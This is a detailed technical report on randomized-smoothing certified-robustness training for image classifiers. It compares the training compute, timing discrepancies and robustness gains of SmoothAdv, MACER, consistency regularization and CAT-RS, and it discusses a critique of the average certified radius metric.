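CAT-RS has the highest ACR at every noise level, and at σ = 0.5 its lead is larger than the variation between training runs. When Jeong, Kim and Shin scored five runs on 2,000 test images, CAT-RS averaged 0.753, compared with 0.736 for SmoothMix and 0.717 for consistency regularization, with standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.006.

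Whether CAT-RS is worth the extra compute depends on the noise level. At σ = 0.25, it gains 0.010 over consistency regularization but uses more than nine times as many passes. At σ = 1, it gains 0.059, but consistency regularization combined with SmoothAdv had already reached 0.816 with 2,300 passes. The clearest improvement is at σ = 0.5, where that combination reached only 0.726.

On ImageNet, the extra compute brought smaller relative gains. At σ = 1, SmoothAdv had an ACR of 1.040 with 1.7 passes per image per epoch, SmoothMix 1.047 with 2.7, and CAT-RS 1.071 with 5.3. With only 500 test images, SmoothMix's lead over SmoothAdv could easily be due to chance. CAT-RS needed about three times as many passes as SmoothAdv for a 3% higher ACR. It also had 44% accuracy on unattacked images, the same as Gaussian augmentation and 4 points above SmoothAdv.

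## How large are the measured overheads, and why do the published figures disagree?

In published CIFAR-10 timings, SmoothAdv takes between 5 and 63 times as long to train as Gaussian augmentation. MACER takes 3 to 47 times as long, and consistency regularization takes 1.9 times as long in both available measurements. Part of the spread is real, because the papers timed SmoothAdv with different numbers of noise samples. Most of the rest comes from baselines that ran unusually slowly, which makes the overhead of every other method look smaller than it is.

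### Four sets of timings

Zhai and colleagues timed Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv and MACER at σ = 0.25 on one machine with a P100 GPU, using each method's original code. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* reports a similar test at σ = 0.5 on a TITAN X (Pascal), with consistency regularization added. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) gives times in seconds per epoch. Its method averages the outputs of several base classifiers, each trained separately. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) compares three methods against a baseline of standard training rather than Gaussian augmentation.

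The table lists these timings alongside the pass counts from the earlier sections. The factors in the last two columns were calculated for this report, except those Vaishnavi and colleagues measured. They published only ratios for SmoothAdv and MACER, so the hours in those rows are calculated from those ratios and the 18.98 hours they report for SmoothMix. For the two SmoothAdv runs of Horváth and colleagues, the table lists the m and T that best fit the ratios, so those two rows are weaker evidence than the others.

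| Paper and card | Method | m | T | Epochs | Time | Baseline and its time | Measured factor | Factor by passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, P100 | SmoothAdv | 8 | 10 | 150 | 82.92 h | Gaussian, 1.31 h | 63 | 61 |
| Zhai and colleagues, P100 | MACER | 16 | 0 | 440 | 61.60 h | Gaussian, 1.31 h | 47 | 47 |
| Jeong and Shin, TITAN X | Consistency | 2 | 0 | 150 | 8.7 h | Gaussian, 4.6 h | 1.9 | 2 |
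| Jeong and Shin, TITAN X | SmoothAdv | 2 | 10 | 150 | 23.1 h | Gaussian, 4.6 h | 5.0 | 15 |
| Jeong and Shin, TITAN X | MACER | 16 | 0 | 150 or 440 | 14.1 h | Gaussian, 4.6 h | 3.1 | 16 or 47 |
| Horváth and colleagues | Consistency | 2 | 0 | one | 79.5 s | Gaussian, 41.8 s | 1.9 | 2 |
| Horváth and colleagues | SmoothAdv | 2 | 10 | one | 660 s | Gaussian, 41.8 s | 16 | 15 |
| Horváth and colleagues | SmoothAdv | 8 | 10 | one | 2,471 s | Gaussian, 41.8 s | 59 | 61 |
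| Vaishnavi and colleagues, Titan V or V100 | SmoothAdv | 8 | 10 | 150 | 176 h | Standard, 3.8 h | 46 | 61 |
| Vaishnavi and colleagues, Titan V or V100 | MACER | 16 | 0 | 440 | 80 h | Standard, 3.8 h | 21 | 47 |
| Vaishnavi and colleagues, Titan V or V100 | SmoothMix | 2 | 4 | 150 | 19.0 h | Standard, 3.8 h | 5.0 | 9.3 |

The GPU for the last three rows is uncertain because the caption of the slowdown table lists a V100, but according to the main text, all training ran on a Titan V. The predictions in those rows assume the standard run lasted 150 epochs.

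### Where hours and pass counts agree

In Zhai and colleagues' measurements, an epoch took 31.4 seconds with Gaussian augmentation, 1,990.1 seconds with SmoothAdv (63 times as long) and 504.0 seconds with MACER (16 times as long). The ratios predicted from pass counts are 61 and 16. These two measured ratios and the three from Horváth and colleagues are all within 5% of the predictions, even though pass counts don't account for hardware or software.

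SmoothAdv's attack code evidently skips the weight gradients and computes only those for the perturbation. With eight samples and ten steps, this takes the equivalent of 61 training passes per image, close to the measured factors of 59 and 63. Computing the weight gradients as well would take 88.

The next table shows each program's speed in training passes per second, calculated for this report by dividing the number of training passes by the time taken.

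| Paper | Gaussian augmentation | Consistency | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 1,590 | – | 1,540 | 1,590 |
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,200 | 1,260 | 1,160 and 1,240 | – |
| Jeong and Shin | 450 | 480 | 1,380 | 2,360 or 6,930 |
| Vaishnavi and colleagues | 580 | – | 720 | 1,230 |

In the first two rows, all the methods take nearly the same time per pass, so training hours are proportional to the number of passes. In the last two rows, Gaussian augmentation takes the most time per pass, so the overhead factors are smaller.

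On a single P100, SmoothAdv was only 3% slower per pass than MACER, so running its attack steps one after another added hardly any time.

### A baseline about three times too slow

The SmoothAdv model that Jeong and Shin timed should take 15 times as long to train as the Gaussian baseline, based on pass count, but they measured a factor of 5. Their SmoothAdv time of 23.1 hours looks normal, since scaling the P100 measurement down from eight noise samples to two gives about 21 hours. But their baseline took 4.6 hours instead of 1.31. At the speed of their SmoothAdv run, it would have taken about 1.5 hours (own arithmetic).

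Slow loading of the training images cannot be the main reason. Consistency regularization loads each image once and makes two noisy copies of it, so if loading took most of the time, training with two copies would take much less than twice as long as training with one. The measured ratio was 1.9. Assuming that loading and similar work take a fixed time per image, they account for only about 12 of the baseline's 110 seconds per epoch, and the training pass accounts for the other 98 (own arithmetic).

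The SmoothAdv run must have had better conditions. SmoothAdv needs two training passes per image in addition to its 20 attack steps. If each of those passes had taken 98 seconds per epoch, only about 346 seconds would remain for the attack, or 17 seconds per step. A step should have taken about 66 seconds, because it has two thirds of the arithmetic of a training pass. Jeong and Shin trained the baselines separately, each with its official code, so a different software version or another job on the same machine could explain the gap.

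The slow baseline also understated the speed advantage of their own method. They report that consistency regularization trains 2.7 times faster than SmoothAdv, but by pass count it should be 7.7 times faster, and the timings of Horváth and colleagues give 8.3 for what appears to be the same SmoothAdv setting. The factor of 1.9 over Gaussian augmentation is still correct because both runs were slow to the same degree.

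The 14.1 hours reported for MACER are even more doubtful. If that run lasted the default 440 epochs, the TITAN X performed about 6,930 training passes per second, more than four times the rate on the P100, a card of the same generation and similar arithmetic speed. At 150 epochs, the rate would be 2,360, which is still fast but believable. Jeong and Shin write that they trained their CIFAR-10 models for 150 epochs, so they may have timed MACER on that schedule too.

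At the same speed, 440 epochs would take about 41 hours, making the default MACER recipe 1.8 times slower than SmoothAdv at this noise level rather than 1.6 times faster (own arithmetic). The ACR of 0.691 printed beside the 14.1 hours matches the evaluation of MACER's released model, so the time and the score in that row may come from training runs of different lengths.

### Epochs, batch size and the 2022 slowdown factors

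Vaishnavi and colleagues report slowdowns of 46.2 times for SmoothAdv, 20.9 for MACER and 5.0 for SmoothMix. These are all smaller than the 61, 47 and 9.3 predicted from pass counts, possibly because of the length of the standard training run used as the baseline. The paper does not state how many epochs that run lasted. Its Gaussian baseline ran for 200 epochs, and if the standard run did too, the predictions fall to 46, 35 and 7.0 (own arithmetic). The prediction for SmoothAdv is then close to the measured slowdown, but MACER and SmoothMix are still faster than predicted.

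However, the training times suggest a shorter baseline run. Gaussian augmentation took 4.80 hours, or 86 seconds per epoch, and the standard run works out at 3.8 hours. Adding noise takes almost no computation, so an epoch of standard training should also take about 86 seconds, which makes 3.8 hours enough for about 160 epochs. The close fit for SmoothAdv is then probably a coincidence, and the low factors need a different explanation.

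Batch size may well explain the differences in speed. ResNet-110 has many small layers, and the GPU takes a fixed amount of time to start work on each one. A larger batch divides that time among more inputs. Speed does rise with batch size across the three methods. The Gaussian baseline used batches of 128 images and ran at 580 training passes per second, SmoothAdv probably used 256 and ran at 720, and MACER processed 1,024 noisy inputs together and ran at 1,230.

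On this reading, MACER is faster than its pass count suggests mainly because the baseline leaves much of the GPU's capacity unused. A larger batch could speed up Gaussian augmentation in the same way, although the learning rate might then need adjusting. Larger batches do not always help, since batches of 256 and 1,024 gave the same speed on the P100. If MACER trained for 150 epochs in the Jeong and Shin timings, it ran 1.7 times as fast per pass as SmoothAdv, the same ratio as in the 2022 data.

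The overhead depends on the network as well. Vaishnavi and colleagues also trained three newer architectures with both SmoothMix and Gaussian augmentation. The pass count is the same for each architecture, but the measured overhead factor per epoch varied almost threefold (own arithmetic).

| Network | Gaussian augmentation, seconds per epoch | SmoothMix, seconds per epoch | Measured factor | Factor by passes |
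|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 86 | 456 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| RegNetX | 55 | 369 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 82 | 1,085 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| DLA | 55 | 854 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

Batch size can explain the factors below 9.3 but not those above it. For ResNeXt-29 and DLA, the SmoothMix program must have used the card less efficiently than the baseline program, and the timings don't show why. The slowdown of 5.0 in the paper's table therefore applies to ResNet-110 on that machine. On DLA, the measured slowdown would have been about three times as large.

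### The same recipe on different hardware

Hours from different papers are even harder to compare. The default MACER recipe on CIFAR-10 took 61.6 hours on the P100, about 80 hours on the Titan V used by Vaishnavi and colleagues, and 32.8 hours on the V100 used by Liu and colleagues. The Titan V and the V100 use the same chip design, so the card does not explain why the Titan V run took more than twice as long as the V100 run. Differences in software versions and numerical precision could explain the gap.

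Training times for Gaussian augmentation vary by a similar amount. For 150 epochs, the four papers' figures come to 1.3, 1.7, 3.6 and 4.6 hours (own arithmetic). Papers with baselines of 1.3 and 4.6 hours can report overhead factors that differ 3.5-fold for identical SmoothAdv runs. A better way to estimate the time for a planned run is therefore to time one epoch of Gaussian augmentation on the intended machine, with a batch large enough to keep the GPU busy, and multiply by the pass count and the number of epochs.

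### Was MACER really four times faster than SmoothAdv?

The SmoothAdv baselines of Zhai and colleagues used eight noise samples at σ = 0.25 but only two at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Judging by the number of passes through the network, the σ = 0.25 model takes four times as long to train as either of the other two.

The MACER paper also reports a 150-epoch run, to address the objection that MACER's results might come from its longer schedule. That run took 21.00 hours, and the paper concludes that MACER is still comparable to SmoothAdv while training four times faster. The paper's table lists SmoothAdv's training time as 82.92 hours at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. MACER's times are also identical at the two noise levels, but that is expected because it uses 16 noisy copies at both. The two SmoothAdv models differ fourfold in computation and would not take the same time to the hundredth of an hour,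 so the figure for σ = 0.5 is almost certainly a copy of the one for σ = 0.25.

The table corrects for this by scaling the time with the number of noise samples (own arithmetic).

| Noise level | SmoothAdv m | Published time | Time scaled to m | MACER, 150 epochs | MACER, 440 epochs | SmoothAdv time divided by 150-epoch MACER time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 8 | 82.92 h | 82.9 h | 21.0 h | 61.6 h | 3.9 |
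| σ = 0.5 | 2 | 82.92 h | 20.7 h | 21.0 h | 61.6 h | 1.0 |

The claim holds at σ = 0.25 for the model the paper lists. At σ = 0.5 the speedup disappears, and the default MACER run takes three times as long as SmoothAdv. Two independent timings support the corrected figure of 20.7 hours. Jeong and Shin measured 23.1 hours for the two-sample model, which the CAT-RS comparison later listed as the time for four samples. Applying the factor of 16 from Horváth and colleagues to the P100 baseline of 1.31 hours gives 20.7 hours.

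Even at σ = 0.25, the fourfold advantage depends on the baseline. Jeong and Shin found nearly identical results at this noise level for ten-step SmoothAdv models with four and eight noise samples. The four-sample model would take about 41 hours to train, so the 150-epoch MACER run would be only twice as fast (own arithmetic).

### Why the overhead is smaller on ImageNet

Zhai and colleagues measured overhead factors between 2 and 4 when training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four P100 GPUs at σ = 0.25. The factors in the table are this report's own calculations.

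| Method | m | T | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total hours | Measured factor, whole run | Factor by passes, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 0 | 90 | 2,154.5 | 53.86 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothAdv, DDN attack | 1 | 2 | 90 | 7,723.8 | 193.10 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 2 | 0 | 120 | 3,537.1 | 117.90 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

On ImageNet, the same methods run with far fewer noisy copies and attack steps than on CIFAR-10. At the CIFAR-10 setting of eight noisy copies and ten attack steps, SmoothAdv would take about 3,300 hours (four and a half months) on the same four cards, and MACER with 16 noisy copies would take about 48 days (own arithmetic). The low overhead on ImageNet therefore reflects researchers' limited compute and does not show that the methods scale better on large images.

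Pass counts predict training time less accurately here than on the P100 with CIFAR-10. MACER used two noisy copies of each image, but its epochs took only 1.64 times as long as those of Gaussian augmentation. One likely reason is that reading, decoding and cropping a photograph takes the same time however many noisy copies are made. If these steps took up 36% of a Gaussian augmentation epoch, they would account for the whole gap between 1.64 and 2 (own arithmetic).

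SmoothAdv deviates in the other direction. Each of its two attack steps added about 2,785 seconds to an epoch, which is more than a whole epoch of Gaussian augmentation took, although a step involves only two thirds of the arithmetic of a training pass. Even if the attack steps also computed weight gradients they didn't need, the predicted factor would rise only to 3. Communication between the cards may account for some of the rest. SmoothAdv makes three forward passes in sequence for every batch, and a common multi-card setup copies the weights to all the cards at the start of each forward pass.

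A later ImageNet timing for MACER looks far too low. Liu and colleagues report 70 hours on a V100, whereas the earlier run took 472 card-hours on four P100s. A single V100 would have to be 6.7 times as fast as a P100 to explain the difference, but on CIFAR-10 theirs was only 1.9 times as fast, so their ImageNet run probably used several cards.

Zhai and colleagues emphasize that MACER needed 39% less training time than SmoothAdv on ImageNet. The SmoothAdv model in that comparison used two DDN attack steps, while their other two ImageNet baselines, at σ = 0.5 and 1, used a single PGD step. If a PGD step takes as long as a DDN step, a one-step model would train in about 123 hours, and MACER's saving would shrink from 39% to about 5% (own arithmetic).

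## What robustness does the extra compute buy?

On CIFAR-10, training with an attack gives at most about 3 percentage points more certified accuracy than consistency regularization, mostly at large radii. Both methods improve on Gaussian augmentation by far more than that. The size of these gains depends on the measure, because the average certified radius (ACR) rises with improvements on images that are already easy.

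### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* compares the methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table's results come from an earlier version of the paper, in which the consistency loss had a single weight, here λ = 20. The last column gives certified accuracy at radius 0.75 for σ = 0.25, at 1.5 for σ = 0.5 and at 2.25 for σ = 1. The pass counts were calculated for this report.

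| Noise level σ | Training | Training passes per image, whole run | ACR | Accuracy on unattacked images | Certified accuracy at the large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian augmentation | 150 | 0.424 | 76.6% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | Consistency regularization | 300 | 0.551 | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 4,600 | 0.544 | 73.4% | 47.5% |
| 0.25 | MACER | 7,040 | 0.531 | 79.5% | 40.6% |
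| 0.5 | Gaussian augmentation | 150 | 0.525 | 65.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | Consistency regularization | 300 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 2,300 | 0.717 | 53.1% | 29.1% |
| 0.5 | MACER | 7,040 | 0.691 | 64.2% | 20.2% |
| 1 | Gaussian augmentation | 150 | 0.542 | 47.2% | 7.6% |
| 1 | Consistency regularization | 300 | 0.742 | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| 1 | SmoothAdv | 2,300 | 0.785 | 45.6% | 14.9% |
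| 1 | MACER | 7,040 | 0.744 | 41.4% | 14.5% |

At σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv's attack isn't worth the extra compute. SmoothAdv uses 15 times as many passes as consistency regularization and has a slightly lower ACR. At σ = 0.5, it is 2 points ahead at radius 1.5 but 6 points behind on unattacked images. The attack is worth the compute at σ = 1, where SmoothAdv is ahead by 1 to 2.5 points at every radius from 0 to 2.25.

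Using more compute for SmoothAdv did not help. Jeong and Shin also tested a model trained with eight noise samples, ten attack steps and an attack radius of 1. At σ = 1, its ACR was only 0.682, although training it took four times as much compute as training the model in the table, which used two noise samples and an attack radius of 2.

The loss of accuracy also depends on settings that add no training compute. At σ = 0.5, lowering λ from 20 to 10 reduced the ACR of consistency regularization from 0.737 to 0.725 but raised accuracy on unattacked images from 59.0% to 64.8%. With λ = 10, consistency regularization had higher certified accuracy than MACER and the eight-sample SmoothAdv model at every radius Jeong and Shin report.

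MACER at σ = 0.25 is the only case in the table where accuracy on unattacked images rose, probably because of its 16 noisy copies rather than its radius term. Sun and colleagues trained a network with plain Gaussian augmentation on four noisy copies per image, which takes 600 passes, and it reached 81.3% accuracy and an ACR of 0.486. Its ACR gain over single-copy augmentation was about half that of consistency regularization. At σ = 1, the extra copies did not raise ACR (0.534). At low noise, then, some of the gain from the more elaborate methods comes from training on more copies.

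The ranking also holds on smaller networks. With ResNet-20 at σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin measured an ACR of 0.699 for consistency regularization, 0.692 for the better of two SmoothAdv settings and 0.661 for MACER. Gaussian augmentation scored 0.524, about the same as with the 110-layer network, so the extra layers added little without a better training method.

### The attack on ImageNet

The table gives Jeong and Shin's results for ResNet-50, where SmoothAdv used one noise sample and one attack step.

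| Noise level σ | Training | Training passes per image and epoch | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 0.733 | 57% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Consistency regularization | 2 | 0.809 | 54% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 1.7 | 0.825 | 54% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 0.875 | 44% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
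| 1 | Consistency regularization | 2 | 1.008 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 18% |
| 1 | SmoothAdv | 1.7 | 1.040 | 40% | 34% | 27% | 20% |

SmoothAdv has the highest ACR at both noise levels and needs slightly less compute than consistency regularization. At σ = 1, it scores 8 points higher than Gaussian augmentation at radii 2 and 3, but 4 points lower on unattacked images. Its lead of about 2 points over consistency regularization could be due to chance, since the test sample has only 500 images.

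Zhai and colleagues report ImageNet ACRs of 0.831 and 1.008 for MACER at these noise levels. These scores may be too high, because other researchers got lower scores than Zhai and colleagues when they measured MACER again on CIFAR-10.

### Why MACER's scores fell

| Noise level σ | ACR in the MACER paper | ACR measured by Jeong and Shin | ACR measured by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.529 |
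| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.744 | 0.760 |

Jeong and Shin traced the discrepancy to the 500 consecutive test images that MACER's code certifies by default. These were evidently somewhat easier for the network than the rest of the test set. At σ = 0.25, ACR measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 0.015, so a difference of 0.025 is not unusual (own arithmetic).

The same shift did not affect the competing methods. On the full test set, SmoothAdv's ACR rose slightly, from 0.538 to 0.544 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.709 to 0.717 at σ = 0.5. Zhai and colleagues used the original published numbers for their baselines where they could, so they probably compared scores from different images, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

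MACER's 150-epoch rerun also scored 0.531 at σ = 0.25, but this was a coincidence, because its score at σ = 0.5 differed from the remeasured score.

The older numbers still appear in recent work. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) lists MACER's certified accuracy as 59% at radius 0.5 and 38% at radius 1, just ahead of consistency regularization. On the full test set, MACER's best results at these radii are 55.8% and 34.8%, and consistency regularization is ahead at both. Small test samples also remain common. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) uses 500 CIFAR-10 images, but takes 50 from each class, which at least keeps the classes balanced.

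### How a useless classifier can earn a high ACR

In the version of their paper published at the ICML conference in 2025, Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR altogether. They start with a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the most common class. With K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the images. On those, every noisy copy gets the correct class, so the certified radius is the largest that the procedure can return. Therefore

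ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

where N is the number of noisy copies used in certification and α is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate. The right-hand side grows without limit as N increases, so this classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR.

However, the growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, with the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38, below every model in the first table. Matching Gaussian augmentation's ACR of 0.542 would take about 230 million copies per image (own arithmetic). The theorem alone does not change any published ranking on CIFAR-10.

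In a second, more troubling example, Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem at σ = 1. One is the constant classifier, and the other gets 90% of the noisy copies of every image right. The second is better because it classifies every image correctly.

| Noisy copies N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
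| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers by ACR changes twice as the number of copies grows, and above 200 copies the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. At 100,000 copies, its ACR is about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the better classifier (this report's calculation).

This happens because the radius formula is steep near pA = 1. At σ = 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Raising it from 0 to 0.49 leaves the image with no certified radius.

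Sun and colleagues found the same bias in trained networks. At all three noise levels on CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation had the largest share of images with a pA above any threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65, which corresponds to radii up to roughly 0.4σ (own arithmetic). The other methods were better only at larger radii. CAT-RS, the existing method with the highest ACR, was also the most biased towards easy images. Its average gradient from an easy image was 4.28 times as large as from a hard one, compared with 0.45 times for Gaussian augmentation.

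ACR has influenced how researchers report progress. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten claimed the best results to date, and seven of those based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### A record ACR from neglecting hard images

To test whether focusing on easy images is enough to raise ACR, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian augmentation in three ways. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 150 epochs with four noisy copies of each image.

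1. Train normally for the first 60 or 70 epochs. Then estimate pA for every training image from 100 noisy copies and permanently discard the images below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level.
2. Every ten epochs, estimate the certified radius of each remaining image from 16 noisy copies and draw images with larger radii more often. The easiest images appear up to 1.6 times as often as the hardest (own arithmetic).
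3. For each noisy copy that the network classifies correctly, search for similar noise that causes an error. The search takes up to three, six or four steps at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

The search in step 3 changes the direction of the noise vector but not its length. All noise vectors of the same length are equally likely under the Gaussian distribution, so the search can move far from the original draw without producing implausible noise. The search doesn't change copies that the network already misclassifies, so the extra compute goes to the copies it classifies correctly.

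At σ = 1, the recipe discarded 42% of the training images and still raised the best ACR from 0.815 to 0.844. The reported records at lower noise are less certain. At σ = 0.25, the main result is 0.564, compared with 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the average over three runs was 0.561. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting achieved 85% to 97% of the best ACR gain over Gaussian augmentation.

Sun and colleagues do not report training hours. Their CIFAR-10 recipe takes at most about 1,400 training passes per image at σ = 0.25, 2,000 at σ = 0.5 and 1,600 at σ = 1, including the pA estimates (own arithmetic). That is fewer than the 2,800 for CAT-RS but five to seven times as many as for consistency regularization. The actual number may be lower because the search can stop as soon as it finds an error.

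Most of that compute goes to the search, which also accounts for most of the lost accuracy. The table shows the ablation at σ = 0.5 with the four-copy baseline from the paper's main results, because the ablation's own baseline matches Jeong and Shin's single-copy network and would make the gains look larger.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
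| Gaussian augmentation, four copies | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| With discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |
| With the noise search only | 0.701 | 63.4% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 22.1% |
| With all three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Discarding and reweighting take about 680 passes in total, slightly more than the baseline's 600 (own arithmetic). They raised certified accuracy by 5 to 9 points at the larger radii, with almost no loss of accuracy on unattacked images. This complicates the critique, since a method that favours easy images can also produce a better classifier by almost any measure. But overall accuracy does not show which images the classifier handles worse. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns certain difficult faces.

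### Comparing methods at fixed radii

Dividing ACR by training time makes the problem worse. The constant classifier needs no training, so its ACR per GPU-hour is infinite. Among the trained models at σ = 0.5, Gaussian augmentation would rank first at 3.5 ACR per thousand passes, followed by consistency regularization at 2.5, SmoothAdv at 0.3 and MACER at 0.1 (own arithmetic). Counting only the gain over Gaussian augmentation would put consistency regularization first. It would still rank λ = 20 above λ = 10, even though the larger weight lowers certified accuracy at every radius up to 0.75.

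Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If everyone certifies with the same number of noisy copies, researchers should report the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius. If the number varies, they should publish the distribution of pA over the test images, so that others can calculate certified accuracy for another setting without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with only 100 copies and a 1% error rate requires a pA of at least 0.81. In Sun and colleagues' own model, 31.6% of test images meet that threshold, which is therefore the expected certified accuracy.

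There seems to be no published rebuttal, but papers still differ in the measures they use. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) reports ACR divided by σ alongside certified accuracy, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses both measures. In their later work on choosing a noise level for each image, Sun and colleagues compare methods by certified accuracy at each radius. Cullen and colleagues list the lack of clear criteria for judging certification schemes among the field's main gaps.

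The next table shows the first proposal applied to CIFAR-10. Each accuracy is the best certified accuracy, in percent, across the three noise levels and, where Jeong and Shin tested several settings, across those settings. The four-copy baseline and the last two rows come from Sun and colleagues. I calculated the pass counts, which cover one model.

| Training | Training passes per image | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 |
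|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation, one copy | 150 | 76.6 | 61.2 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| Gaussian augmentation, four copies | 600 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Consistency regularization | 300 | 75.9 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 46.9 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 2,300 to 4,600 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 37.2 | 33.2 | 29.1 | 24.0 | 17.7 | 14.9 |
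| MACER | 7,040 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 55.8 | 42.3 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 680 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 54.6 | 41.8 | 32.4 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.1 | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| Full recipe of Sun and colleagues | 1,400 to 2,000 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 18.3 |

At radii up to 0.25, training doesn't need an attack, and discarding and reweighting match or beat MACER with a tenth of the passes. At radius 1, consistency regularization gains almost 16 points over single-copy augmentation for 150 extra passes, while the full recipe of Sun and colleagues adds only 1 more point for up to about 1,700 further passes. The noise search and the SmoothAdv attack are most useful at radii of 1.5 and above, where they add 1 to 5 points to the results of consistency regularization.

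Certified accuracy can also be misleading at large radii, because a classifier that always returns one class is certifiably right on every image of that class. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, such a classifier would score 10% at every radius up to 3.8, which equals single-copy Gaussian augmentation at radius 2 and beats the four-copy version from radius 1.75 onwards. Its score would be much higher on data where one class dominates, as is common in network traffic. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) nevertheless adopts certified accuracy on the grounds that it penalizes both wrong predictions and abstentions, so favouring the majority class should not earn a high score.

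## What does a training project cost beyond one run?

Published training times usually cover a single run of one network with already tuned settings. A project also needs compute to train at other noise levels, to tune the settings, and sometimes to train several networks whose predictions are combined. On CIFAR-10, training with SmoothAdv at three noise levels takes about ten times as much compute as training with consistency regularization, and a modest search over all of SmoothAdv's settings can raise that ratio to 60.

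### One network for each noise level

No single noise level suits both small and large radii, so researchers train a separate network for each level. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* uses three levels on CIFAR-10 (0.25, 0.5 and 1), and Salman and colleagues add a fourth at 0.12.

A table that gives the best certified accuracy at each radius therefore reports results from a set of networks, but a developer who knows in advance which radius matters can train just one.

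The number of training passes doesn't depend on σ, so training at three noise levels normally triples the total. On CIFAR-10, the total for all three levels is 450 passes per training image for Gaussian augmentation, 900 for consistency regularization and about 21,100 for MACER. The selected SmoothAdv models take 9,200, because the model for σ = 0.25 uses four noise samples and the other two models use two each. CAT-RS takes about 11,900, which is less than three times its full single-run total, because all three networks share one set of soft targets (own arithmetic).

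Salman and colleagues needed two to six days on four V100 cards to train each ImageNet network, and some researchers use shorter runs. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Linyi Li and colleagues (2022) cut ImageNet training from the usual 90 epochs to 10 to save computation.

### What it took to find SmoothAdv's settings

Salman and colleagues searched over two attack methods, five attack step counts, four attack radii and four noise sample counts on CIFAR-10. That makes 160 combinations at each noise level and 640 in all. Their tables give results for about 350 of these, which is consistent with Jeong and Shin's description of "hundreds of models".

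Training those 350 networks takes roughly 840,000 passes per training image, about 90 times as many as training the three selected models. At the speed Zhai and colleagues measured for SmoothAdv, this would take more than ten months on one P100 card (own arithmetic). Some of this training served to study the method, so tuning alone would take less. Anyone using the same network and data can adopt the published settings without repeating the search.

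Some of the compute went to training runs that failed. At least three of the networks ended up with 9% or 10% certified accuracy at every radius they could reach, the same as a classifier that always returns one class. Training one of them used eight noise samples and ten attack steps, so it took as many passes as the three selected models combined.

The ImageNet search was much smaller. Salman and colleagues fixed the number of noise samples at one and trained 24 networks, one for each combination of two attacks, four attack radii and three noise levels. At two to six days each on four GPUs, the search would take about 190 to 580 GPU-days (own arithmetic).

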